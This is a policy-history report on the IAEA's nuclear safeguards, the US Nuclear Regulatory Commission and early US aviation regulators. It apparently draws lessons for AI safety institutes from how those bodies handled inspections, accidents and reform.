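When accounting shows that material is missing, somebody may have removed it, or the measurements may have been slightly off. In a 1967 trial at an American reprocessing plant, the unexplained amount was less than 0.3 percent of the uranium that passed through. At a plant handling 5,000 kilograms of plutonium, 0.3 percent would be 15 kilograms. The agency's guidelines assume that a country needs 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, for a first bomb. Accounting is therefore much better at ruling out diversion in a country with a few research reactors than in one with a large reprocessing industry.

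INFCIRC/153 covered far more material than the earlier systems, but it gave inspectors less freedom inside each plant. The EURATOM states got routine inspections limited to "strategic points" agreed in advance. Inspectors could go elsewhere only through a special inspection, which needed the state's consent or an order from the board. Until the 1990s, the agency never used one to look for undeclared material. A state could also withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a nuclear submarine.

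The EURATOM states and Japan refused to ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. Their safeguards agreements took effect only in 1977, when the agency regained the access to Western Europe that it had lost in its second year.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq's agreement under INFCIRC/153 dated from 1972. Twice a year, inspectors checked the fuel of two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The site had more than 80 other buildings, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and a high earth bank hid much of it from view. Some of those buildings housed central parts of a secret weapons programme that had apparently begun in 1981.

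The agency learned how large the programme was only after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered the agency to find and dismantle all of it, and required Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere without notice. Iraqi officials still obstructed them, and once held a team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents. Within months the inspectors had found three separate efforts to enrich uranium and evidence of a bomb design.

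Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb depended on what people were measuring. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, thought it could have had enough fissile material for one within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers concluded in 1992 that a crude working weapon was at least three years away.

In one sense the safeguards had worked, since inspectors found all the declared weapons-usable uranium untouched. But the accounting was flawed, because the agency had set the frequency of inspections by the amount of uranium at each reactor, even though Iraq's total stock was enough for a weapon. Documents that Iraq handed over in 1995 revealed a plan to seize this uranium just after an inspection and make a single bomb, though Fischer thinks the plan implausible.

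Many people concluded that the agency had failed the first real test of its safeguards and might never have found the programme without the war. Fischer calls this judgement unduly harsh, because the agency reacted quickly once the facts were known. His defence is fair for the agency's conduct in 1991, but the criticism was mainly about the ten years before.

Hans Blix, then the director general, told the board that the agency could find secret programmes if it had intelligence about where to look, a right to go there at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council. The agency could not provide any of these itself.

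### North Korea, South Africa and the Additional Protocol

North Korea soon tested all three. It accepted comprehensive safeguards in April 1992, almost five years late, and declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's analysis of samples showed that there had been several. The United States supplied satellite images of two camouflaged buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and the waste might have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. Blix demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the board reported the breach to the Security Council.

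The agency had detected the false declaration within about a year, much better than it had done in Iraq, but could do little in response. The Security Council only "invited" North Korea to comply. In 1994 the country hastily unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed most of the evidence about past operations, and gave notice that it was leaving the agency. A deal with the United States that October froze the known plants in return for two modern reactors, but postponed inspection of the suspected waste stores for at least five years. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

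South Africa, by contrast, cooperated. It scrapped its nuclear weapons, joined the NPT in 1991 and let the agency make its first full assessment of whether a state had declared everything. President F. W. de Klerk said that changes in international security had made the weapons counterproductive. Inspectors learned how to check whether a declaration was complete, but the case is weak evidence of how they would fare against a government with something to hide.

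After Iraq, the agency began a reform called Programme 93 + 2. Inspectors already had legal authority for some of its measures, such as taking environmental samples, which can carry traces of undeclared nuclear work. Other measures needed new powers, which a committee of member states negotiated over 55 meetings. Some European Union countries objected that the new inspections would be intrusive and could expose commercial secrets. The board approved the result, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

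The protocol lets inspectors go beyond the strategic points, enter any building on a nuclear site and visit factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if those factories hold no nuclear material. States must also tell the agency more about their nuclear activities. At Tuwaitha, these powers would have let inspectors enter the buildings next to the reactors. But each state must agree to the protocol separately, so a government planning to cheat can refuse it.

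### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Until Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency had been tracking a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), based on a confidential IAEA report, says they have been unable to do so since the strikes.

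The IAEA's access in Iran partly recovered and then shrank again. By November 2025 the agency had carried out more than a dozen inspections since its return, at facilities the strikes had not hit (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. That June, after the two sides signed a memorandum to end it, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. But Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

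Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle to inspections. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the end of November Iran was still rejecting demands for access.

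In June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day that Israel, a member state of the agency, began bombing Iran. The visit was cancelled because of the attack, and better inspection methods could not have prevented the cancellation. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

### Did assistance help states to build weapons?

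The IAEA also has a mandate to spread nuclear technology, which could undermine its safeguards. A country that learns to run reactors and handle nuclear fuel gains some of the skills it would need to build a weapon. According to Reyes, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich holds that states which have benefited from technical assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Two statistical studies by political scientists found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's study covered more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's covered the IAEA's own assistance. Only the second bears directly on the IAEA, because much of the cooperation Fuhrmann counted would have happened without the agency.

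The association between civilian nuclear assistance and weapons programmes is hard to interpret as cause and effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, and a hostile neighbour might lead a government to seek both the bomb and the help. Researchers can control for threats and wealth, but they cannot observe secret intentions. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so even if assistance doubled the risk, the great majority of recipients would never start a weapons programme.

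Fischer argues that nuclear technology would have spread anyway, and that the choice was whether to spread it with or without controls. In his view, a country's security needs determined whether it built weapons. The promise of assistance also attracted developing countries to the agency, even though many of them did not want its inspectors. But withholding assistance was a weak way to enforce the rules. Three days after the board cut off assistance to punish North Korea in June 1994, the country gave notice that it was leaving the agency.

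France sold Iraq the large reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Fischer questions the wisdom of selling such a powerful reactor to a country with almost no civilian use for it. The IAEA secretariat had no authority to raise the matter.

### What the first ten years foretold

The agency's early troubles were a poor guide to how much it would later be asked to do. In early 1961 it had rules for small reactors only, had lost Western Europe to a rival, and had a board on which the Soviet Union opposed its most important work. A forecaster might reasonably have expected it to survive as a modest provider of isotopes and fellowships. Ten years later it was preparing to inspect all the peaceful nuclear material in dozens of countries.

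The terms on which governments accepted the agency were a better guide. In 1961 it could inspect only what a state let it inspect, and it could not compel a state that refused. Both limits mattered in North Korea in 1993 and in Iran in 2026. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) describes how American planners in the 1940s wanted an international authority to run dangerous nuclear plants itself, and rejected inspecting national programmes as too weak. Governments later adopted inspection because they thought an imperfect system better than none. Ozga finds that it had the weaknesses the planners had predicted, although later reforms brought back some of their ideas.

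Most of the large changes to the agency came from outside it. The Soviet Union changed its policy for its own reasons, diplomats in Geneva wrote the NPT, and a war opened Iraq to inspectors. Fischer sees a pattern in which governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when nothing had gone wrong, and gave it a larger role after a violation or a serious accident.

The agency's staff still made a difference because they were ready to use opportunities they could not create themselves. Eklund gave the agency a more scientific character and gradually won the confidence of both blocs. In 1958 the lack of a working safeguards system had helped EURATOM win the argument in Washington, but by the time the NPT came into force, the agency had trained inspectors and a decade of experience, and could take on the new work. Later, after the failure in Iraq, Blix's secretariat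 drew up specific proposals that member states could adopt.

Whether the IAEA counts as a success depends on the task and the date. It has been good at accounting for declared material and poor at gaining access against a government's will. It was very bad at finding secret programmes until 1991 and has been better since. An observer in 1990 would probably have rated it highly because it had never found a state in violation of a safeguards agreement, even though Iraq's secret programme was by then about nine years old.

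## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a new agency and its first major accident

From the start, the NRC could deny a plant a license or order it to shut down, a power that the IAEA has never had and most of the AI institutes lack. Even so, within five years of opening in January 1975, it had dealt with a dangerous fire, a public resignation and a partial meltdown, and a presidential commission had recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator.

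### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Before 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) oversaw American reactors. According to the NRC's *History*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety.

The arrangement became harder to defend as reactors grew. Engineers had assumed that the containment building, the heavy structure around a reactor, would hold the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that it might not. Safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a broken pipe lets the normal coolant escape.

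Tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 cast doubt on that system. The NRC's official history, by the agency historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, describes how researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let the coolant escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The tests did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and had different flow channels. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time it was asking President Nixon to back a new type of reactor, the fast breeder, and it had already diverted money to breeders from safety research on existing designs.

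The news got out anyway, and the AEC had to hold hearings on emergency cooling, where its own experts disagreed with one another. The hearings took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. James Schlesinger, the new chairman, had told the industry in 1971 that the agency would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's battles, but critics kept comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse.

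The final push for a separate regulator came from people who wanted more reactors. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could license plants faster. In October 1974 Congress gave reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and regulation to the NRC. Critics of nuclear power hoped the separation would make regulation stricter, while the White House hoped it would speed up licensing, and the NRC has faced both demands ever since.

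### What the new agency inherited

The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished licensing cases. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. But legally, the regulators now had final authority over safety and no longer answered to people whose main job was to develop reactors.

Habits were slower to change. The staff had spent years reviewing designs on paper. Most of their analysis concerned the sudden break of a large pipe, and they paid much less attention to how people ran the plants. In 1974 an AEC official had complained that many utilities did only the minimum the quality rules required, and the agency began a trial in which inspectors worked full time at two plant sites. Inspectors from regional offices visited the other sites occasionally. The NRC decided in 1977 to expand the trial, but most plants still had no resident inspector.

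### A candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks near the cables that ran the control room and safety systems. The flame set fire to the material around the cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

The Browns Ferry fire exposed a weakness in the usual defence against accidents, which was to install at least two of every important system. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if their cables run through the same tray, and a fire destroys that tray one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 900. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and a third pump would not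 prevent it if its cable ran through the same tray.

The NRC responded with new fire protection rules. The plant's equipment and layout dated from the AEC years, so the fire is better evidence about what the NRC inherited than about its own work.

### The WASH-1400 risk study

The NRC soon had to defend an estimate of how likely severe reactor accidents were. In 1972 the AEC had asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the probability. His Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, came out in final form in October 1975. The NRC describes it as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment.

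Rasmussen's team used fault trees. An analyst starts with a bad outcome, such as the loss of all cooling, works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and estimates the probability of each failure. Multiplying and adding these gives the probability of the outcome. The team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The report's executive summary compared the risks of nuclear power favourably with those of dam failures, air crashes, fires and earthquakes.

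Some critics replied that the study had missed many routes to an accident. Others accepted the method but said the data did not support the summary's confident comparisons. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The underlying analysis was better than this suggests. It had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators concentrated on, but the NRC had done little with that finding.

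### The resignations of 1976

Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer who coordinated the licensing review of a reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, resigned on 13 January 1976. According to the NRC, Anders learned of the resignation from the television journalist Mike Wallace during an on-camera interview. Pollard claimed that NRC managers disregarded the views of individual staff. His *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976) set out specific problems, beginning with whether plants could reliably seal the pipes that run through the containment wall.

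Time's *Weighing the Evidence* quotes Pollard as calling Indian Point "an accident waiting to happen". The chairman of Consolidated Edison, which had built it, answered that it had run for twelve years without harming the public. That record was weak evidence of safety, because a plant with a one in 100 chance of a serious accident each year would have an 89 percent chance of getting through twelve years without one.

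An NRC task group then concluded that the agency had given "adequate consideration" to each of his technical points, the NRC reported after congressional hearings that March. The group may have been right about the engineering, but the NRC was judging its own review process, and a finding that it had considered the problems doesn't show that it had fixed them.

Three other engineers who resigned at about the same time, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, worked for the manufacturer General Electric, not the NRC. Time's *The San Jose Three* reports that they left to campaign for a California ballot measure against new reactors. Their departure damaged public trust in nuclear power.

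### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let large amounts of coolant escape from the second of the plant's two reactors. The control panel did not clearly show what was happening. The emergency cooling system, the subject of the earlier hearings, started as designed, but the operators thought the reactor had enough water and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

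The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

The NRC handled the emergency badly, and its confusion added to the alarm. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode, and the news frightened many local people into leaving. The agency then worked out that the vessel contained too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, some because the governor had advised pregnant women and families with small children to go.

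The accident came after about 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If WASH-1400's figure of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years had been right, the chance of a meltdown that early would have been about 2.5 percent. The more natural reading is that WASH-1400 underestimated the risk for the plants as people then ran them, though the accident may have been bad luck.

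### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission and gave it about six months to investigate the accident. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The staff took more than 150 formal depositions, and the commissioners questioned operators, managers, the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC in public hearings. The commission's report, *The Need for Change*, appeared at the end of October 1979.

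The Kemeny Commission concluded that the main problems lay with people and organisations, and that the equipment would have limited the accident if the operators had left it alone. Operators had trained for large failures and knew too little about slow, confusing ones. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer and an NRC inspector had seen the danger, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

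The commission concluded that the NRC was so occupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of existing ones, and that it treated compliance with detailed equipment rules as equivalent to safety. It also found traces of the AEC's promotional outlook in how the NRC regulated, almost five years after the split. The commission judged that the agency, as it then stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, and recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator who would answer to the president. It also called for better operator training, an outside committee to monitor the regulator, and an industry programme to set standards and learn from operating experience.

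GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the inquiries into the accident broadly agreed and that earlier GAO reports had identified many of the same problems. So the NRC had already received warnings from its own staff, GAO and the near miss at Davis-Besse, but it acted on them only in response to the accident.

### The reforms that followed

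Carter kept the five commissioners but replaced Hendrie as chairman. His 1980 reorganisation plan gave the chairman much more authority over management and emergencies and left policy to the full commission. GAO endorsed the compromise.

The changes at the plants mattered more. The NRC set stricter requirements for training, testing and licensing operators, and worked with the industry to expand the use of simulators. It stationed at least two inspectors at every site, and the hours they spent checking plants had doubled by the early 1980s. A new office collected malfunction reports from all plants, so that an event like the one at Davis-Besse would be harder to overlook.

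Emergency planning caused the most conflict. Each utility now had to plan to evacuate people within ten miles of its plant, but the NRC could not force state governments to take part. New York refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial service. Massachusetts refused to help plan for the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided it could assess a utility's own plan by assuming that state officials would help in a real emergency, and it licensed Seabrook on that basis.

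Utilities also created their own organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO has no legal powers. It sends experienced people from other plants to inspect a plant, grades it, and discusses the results privately with the utility's executives. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, concludes that INPO turned an industry with appalling safety practices into a much better one, and describes this as a surprising success of self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' situation after 1979, when a bad accident at any one plant could have ended the business for all of them.

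### Did reactors become safer?

American reactors performed much better in 2000 than in 1980. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, known as trips, in 1980 and roughly one a year by the early 1990s. A trip means that the protection system worked, but also that something went wrong and the crew must manage a sudden change. Events that the NRC classed as significant fell from more than one per reactor per year in the mid-1980s to less than one per year for every ten reactors around 2000. Between 1980 and 2000, reactors' output rose from 56 percent of the maximum possible to almost 90 percent.

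The NRC also tracks accident precursors, events that brought a plant closer to core damage. For each one, analysts take the actual failures as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. The NRC calls an event significant if that probability is at least one in 1,000. Significant precursors were fairly common in the 1970s and have been very rare since the 1990s.

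The absence of another meltdown is less informative than these measures. US reactors have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the true rate were one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the WASH-1400 figure, the chance of no meltdown in that time would still be about 40 percent. A good regulator and a mediocre one could therefore have the same record on meltdowns.

### How much credit belongs to the NRC

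The NRC, INPO and the plant owners changed their practices in the same few years and for the same reason, so comparing figures from before and after 1979 cannot separate their effects. Some improvement would probably have come anyway. Many plants were new in 1980, and their crews were still learning. Owners also had a strong financial reason to avoid trips, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. This reason grew stronger in the 1990s as many states opened their electricity markets to competition.

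INPO probably deserves much of the credit for daily operations. Its inspectors had run plants, and executives could speak to them more frankly than to a regulator that might fine them. But INPO relied on the NRC to deal with companies that ignored it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked because the regulator had already closed the plant. AI institutes that rely on persuasion resemble INPO more than the NRC, and they have no one with powers like the NRC's behind them.

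The NRC also insisted on some improvements that the industry opposed. In 1985 it estimated that poor maintenance had directly caused more than 35 percent of the abnormal events it had reported to Congress over the previous decade. The utilities were already working on the problem and said a new rule was unnecessary, but the NRC adopted one in 1991.

The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives some of the credit to protesters. To oppose particular plants, activists had to learn enough engineering and law to find each plant's faults, and this put pressure on the utilities and the regulator. The argument is reasonable for the 1970s and 1980s, though the protesters' influence would be hard to measure.

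The NRC is an encouraging example of recovery from a bad start. Its first five years went very badly, and the plants it oversaw later ran well. But the accident caused much of the improvement, because it gave the agency and the industry a reason to change after years of warnings had failed to persuade them. A regulator with the same early faults and no accident might have kept them for much longer.

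### Millstone and Davis-Besse

Critics argued that the NRC was still too lenient. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements not yet made, across at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of the underlying problems resolved as early as 1978. One of them, involving the sumps that collect cooling water for reuse after a pipe break, had come back four times in eleven years.

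At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, employees who reported safety problems were harassed, and the NRC fined the owner $100,000, the legal maximum. Employees also objected that operators routinely moved one reactor's whole core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the rules allowed only a third. The NRC had known about the practice for years. After *Time* put the story on its cover in 1996, the NRC's inspector general faulted the agency for acting too late, and the commissioners refused to let any of the three reactors restart without their formal vote. The first restarted in 1998. An NRC task force rated the refuelling practice as a minor risk, so Millstone is better evidence of lax enforcement than of imminent danger.

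Davis-Besse was more dangerous. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a layer of stainless steel less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had suspected cracks in such lids and in late 2001 had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000, which made the event a significant precursor.

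The Kemeny Commission had criticised a similar fault in 1979. The regulator had better data and inspectors by 2002, but it could still give too much weight to an owner's costs. Industry-wide averages had improved so much that they showed little sign of trouble at one bad plant.

### The complaint that regulation became slow and costly

The industry made the opposite complaint. In a 1994 report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, the consultants Towers Perrin called the NRC's approach "negative and punitive" and blamed it for pricing nuclear power out of the market. The institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, conceded that the agency had contributed to rising costs. In 1998 senators threatened deep cuts to the NRC's budget, which people in the field came to call the agency's near-death experience.

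Construction costs had risen sharply. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied for its permit in 1956, got its operating licence in 1960 and cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts. Seabrook applied in 1973, got its licence in 1990 and cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts. Seabrook cost about 23 times as much per megawatt, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for inflation.

The NRC caused some of this by changing requirements while plants were under construction. But Seabrook also faced lawsuits, demonstrations, high interest rates and a hostile state government. Orders for new American reactors stopped in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so the reforms that followed the accident cannot have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it.

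The NRC responded by concentrating on the largest risks. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment throughout its work, partly to remove rules that cost a lot and added little safety. This method, used in WASH-1400, had embarrassed the agency in its first years. The NRC later began rating plants on measured indicators instead of the numerical grades that the industry had called arbitrary.

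### The changes of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the White House have since pushed the NRC much further towards faster licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told it to license reactors efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and ordered a broad revision of the agency's rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear development, which is close to the task Congress took away from the regulators in 1974.

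Three weeks later Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without stating a cause. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Another order from 2025 placed the major rules of independent agencies under White House review. The NRC's fifty-year history and its own statute did not prevent these actions. A law establishing the US center would therefore offer it only partial protection.

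New rules have followed quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. In September the NRC proposed another package, which also covered the oversight of existing plants. The first major reactor rule under the order became final on 22 October. It lets companies support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run for the Energy and War Departments. Applicants must still show that they meet NRC requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration, according to the agency's announcement (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, carried by Newsroom America, 2026). A week later the agency finalised a rule on contested hearings that is meant to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in six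 months (also carried by Newsroom America).

Under a change announced on 12 November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, will concentrate on new designs and the issues that matter most for safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support, and it makes sense to use scarce expertise on unfamiliar reactors. But someone has to decide in advance which issues matter most, and that can be hard to judge. This committee was the first to raise the alarm about core meltdown, in the 1960s, when the AEC still trusted its containment buildings. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault in a familiar type of plant.

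Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace the history of attempts to reform the NRC in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. They find that the current changes are making the agency more efficient, but warn that badly targeted changes could damage its independence and public confidence, which they consider essential to the growth of nuclear power.

Accident statistics will not soon show whether a change has made reactors less safe. With 100 reactors and a meltdown rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, a change that doubled the risk would cause one extra meltdown every 200 years on average. Accident precursors and inspection findings would give an earlier warning, provided the NRC keeps collecting them and acts on them.

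## Aviation regulators: repeated reorganisation after accidents

Congress and successive presidents rearranged American aviation regulation five times between 1926 and 1967, whereas the NRC has kept roughly the same structure since 1975. Two of the aviation changes followed famous crashes. The table shows who held the main safety powers after each change.

| From | Licences, aircraft certificates and airways | Safety rules | Accident investigation |
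|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Aeronautics Branch, Commerce Department | Same | Same |
| 1934 | Bureau of Air Commerce, Commerce Department | Same | Same |
| 1938 | Civil Aeronautics Authority: its Administrator (airways) and five-member board (licences) | The five-member board | Air Safety Board, within the Authority |
| 1940 | Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), Commerce Department | Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) | CAB |
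| 1958 | Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) | FAA | CAB |
| 1967 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Transportation Department | FAA | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |

### The Aeronautics Branch and its secret findings

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for promoting aviation as well as for its safety. The new Aeronautics Branch was in the same department as today's US center, but it could refuse a licence to a pilot or an aircraft. The industry had asked for regulation because, according to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, its leaders believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. The branch's first head, William MacCracken, had helped draft the Act and had been general counsel of an airmail company.

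The branch got much of its expertise from other agencies. The FAA's historical chronology shows that only two of its five main units were formally part of it, and that the people who built the airways worked in the Bureau of Lighthouses. In 1927 the branch took over the transcontinental airway from the Post Office, along with 45 radio operators and almost a hundred mechanics and caretakers.

The U.S. Congress' *1926 Air Commerce Act* (1926) also required the department to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents". But Johnson recounts that the branch soon adopted a policy of keeping its findings secret. Time reported in 1935 that the policy was meant to protect airlines from bad publicity. The policy came under pressure in March 1931, when a Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas and killed all eight people aboard, including Knute Rockne, the country's best-known football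 coach. Investigators found defects in the wing, and the branch temporarily took that model out of passenger service.

In June 1934 Congress amended the law to let the department summon witnesses to accident hearings and to require it to publish a probable cause whenever someone had died or suffered serious injury. Two weeks later the branch became the Bureau of Air Commerce. The amendment mattered more than the new name, which changed little because the branch already ranked as a bureau and kept its staff.

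By then the organisation was short of money. In 1933 it had cut the staff of its regulation service by 15 percent, put 14 aircraft into storage and halved the wattage of its rotating beacons. It had also spent three months without a director after the change of president.

### The crash that killed Senator Cutting

At about 3:30 a.m. on 6 May 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) DC-2 flying from Los Angeles to Newark crashed near Atlanta, Missouri. The crew had found Kansas City under fog and were trying to reach an emergency airfield farther on. Both pilots and three passengers died, including Bronson Cutting, a senator from New Mexico. Eight people survived with serious injuries.

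Two Commerce Department officials heard 59 witnesses. Their report, the Bureau of Air Commerce's *Statement of probable cause concerning an Aircraft Accident* (1935), noted that the bureau had no record of the pilot's latest quarterly medical examination and that the co-pilot lacked the rating for scheduled airline work. The bureau blamed the Weather Bureau for failing to forecast the conditions, and the pilot and TWA's ground staff for misjudgements. But the bureau ran the radio beacons and enforced the airline rules, so it was investigating an accident for which it might have been partly responsible.

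The Senate started its own inquiry under Royal Copeland of New York. Time's *Transport* reported that witnesses condemned the bureau for five days at the hearings in 1936. TWA's president testified that the Kansas City radio beam had been off while Cutting's plane was overhead. A Senate investigator said the bureau blamed weather or airline crews for more than 80 percent of crashes. Another had visited a weather post in Virginia where the observer was away and his wife, who was in charge, told him it was cloudy, judging from where she sat.

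The most damaging witness was Jay Mount, who had inspected the airways for the bureau in 1934. He said lights meaning "danger" at one airfield meant "safety" at another, and that the bureau had fired him after he reported such problems to the committee. The bureau's director, Eugene Vidal, admitted that its beacons and lights were inadequate but denied that his inspectors were negligent.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Safety in the air* (1936), which dealt largely with the Cutting crash, blamed faulty navigation aids. The committee was hardly neutral, since it was investigating the death of a colleague, and TWA had an interest in blaming the beacons. The testimony is better evidence that the bureau had neglected its airways than that a beacon caused this crash.

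Part of the trouble was money. In 1935 the bureau could not afford to run air traffic control along the airways, so a group of airlines opened the first control centre, at Newark. The bureau took over that centre and two others in July 1936 and hired 15 of their employees, who became the first federal airway controllers. There were five major crashes the following winter, in what Time's *Transport* called the grimmest two months in American flying history. Vidal announced his resignation at the end of February 1937.

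### Independence in 1938 and its reversal in 1940

The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 took aviation out of the Commerce Department. The Cutting controversy helped it pass, but much of the argument in Congress was about who should control airline fares and routes. Members had introduced more than 30 bills on the subject since 1934. Time's *Transport* (1938) adds that the Commerce and Post Office departments had resisted a central authority because both would lose political influence.

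The Act divided the new Civil Aeronautics Authority into three parts. A five-member board wrote safety rules and controlled fares and routes, an Administrator ran the airways and promoted aviation, and a three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents. The president could dismiss the Administrator at will but needed a legal cause to remove members of either board.

The old bureau moved into the Authority with its regional offices and a new set of regulations, although its director resigned. Officials had issued the earlier rules for years without the signature of the Secretary of Commerce, and it was doubtful whether a court would enforce most of them. Two legal scholars began rewriting the rules in 1936, and the main part of the new set took effect in November 1937.

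The independent Air Safety Board lasted less than two years. In 1940 President Roosevelt abolished it and split the Authority on the advice of his budget office. No accident prompted the change. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) took over investigations as well as safety rules. The Administrator's organisation became the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) and returned to the Commerce Department. The House voted against the plan, but the Senate let it through by 46 to 34.

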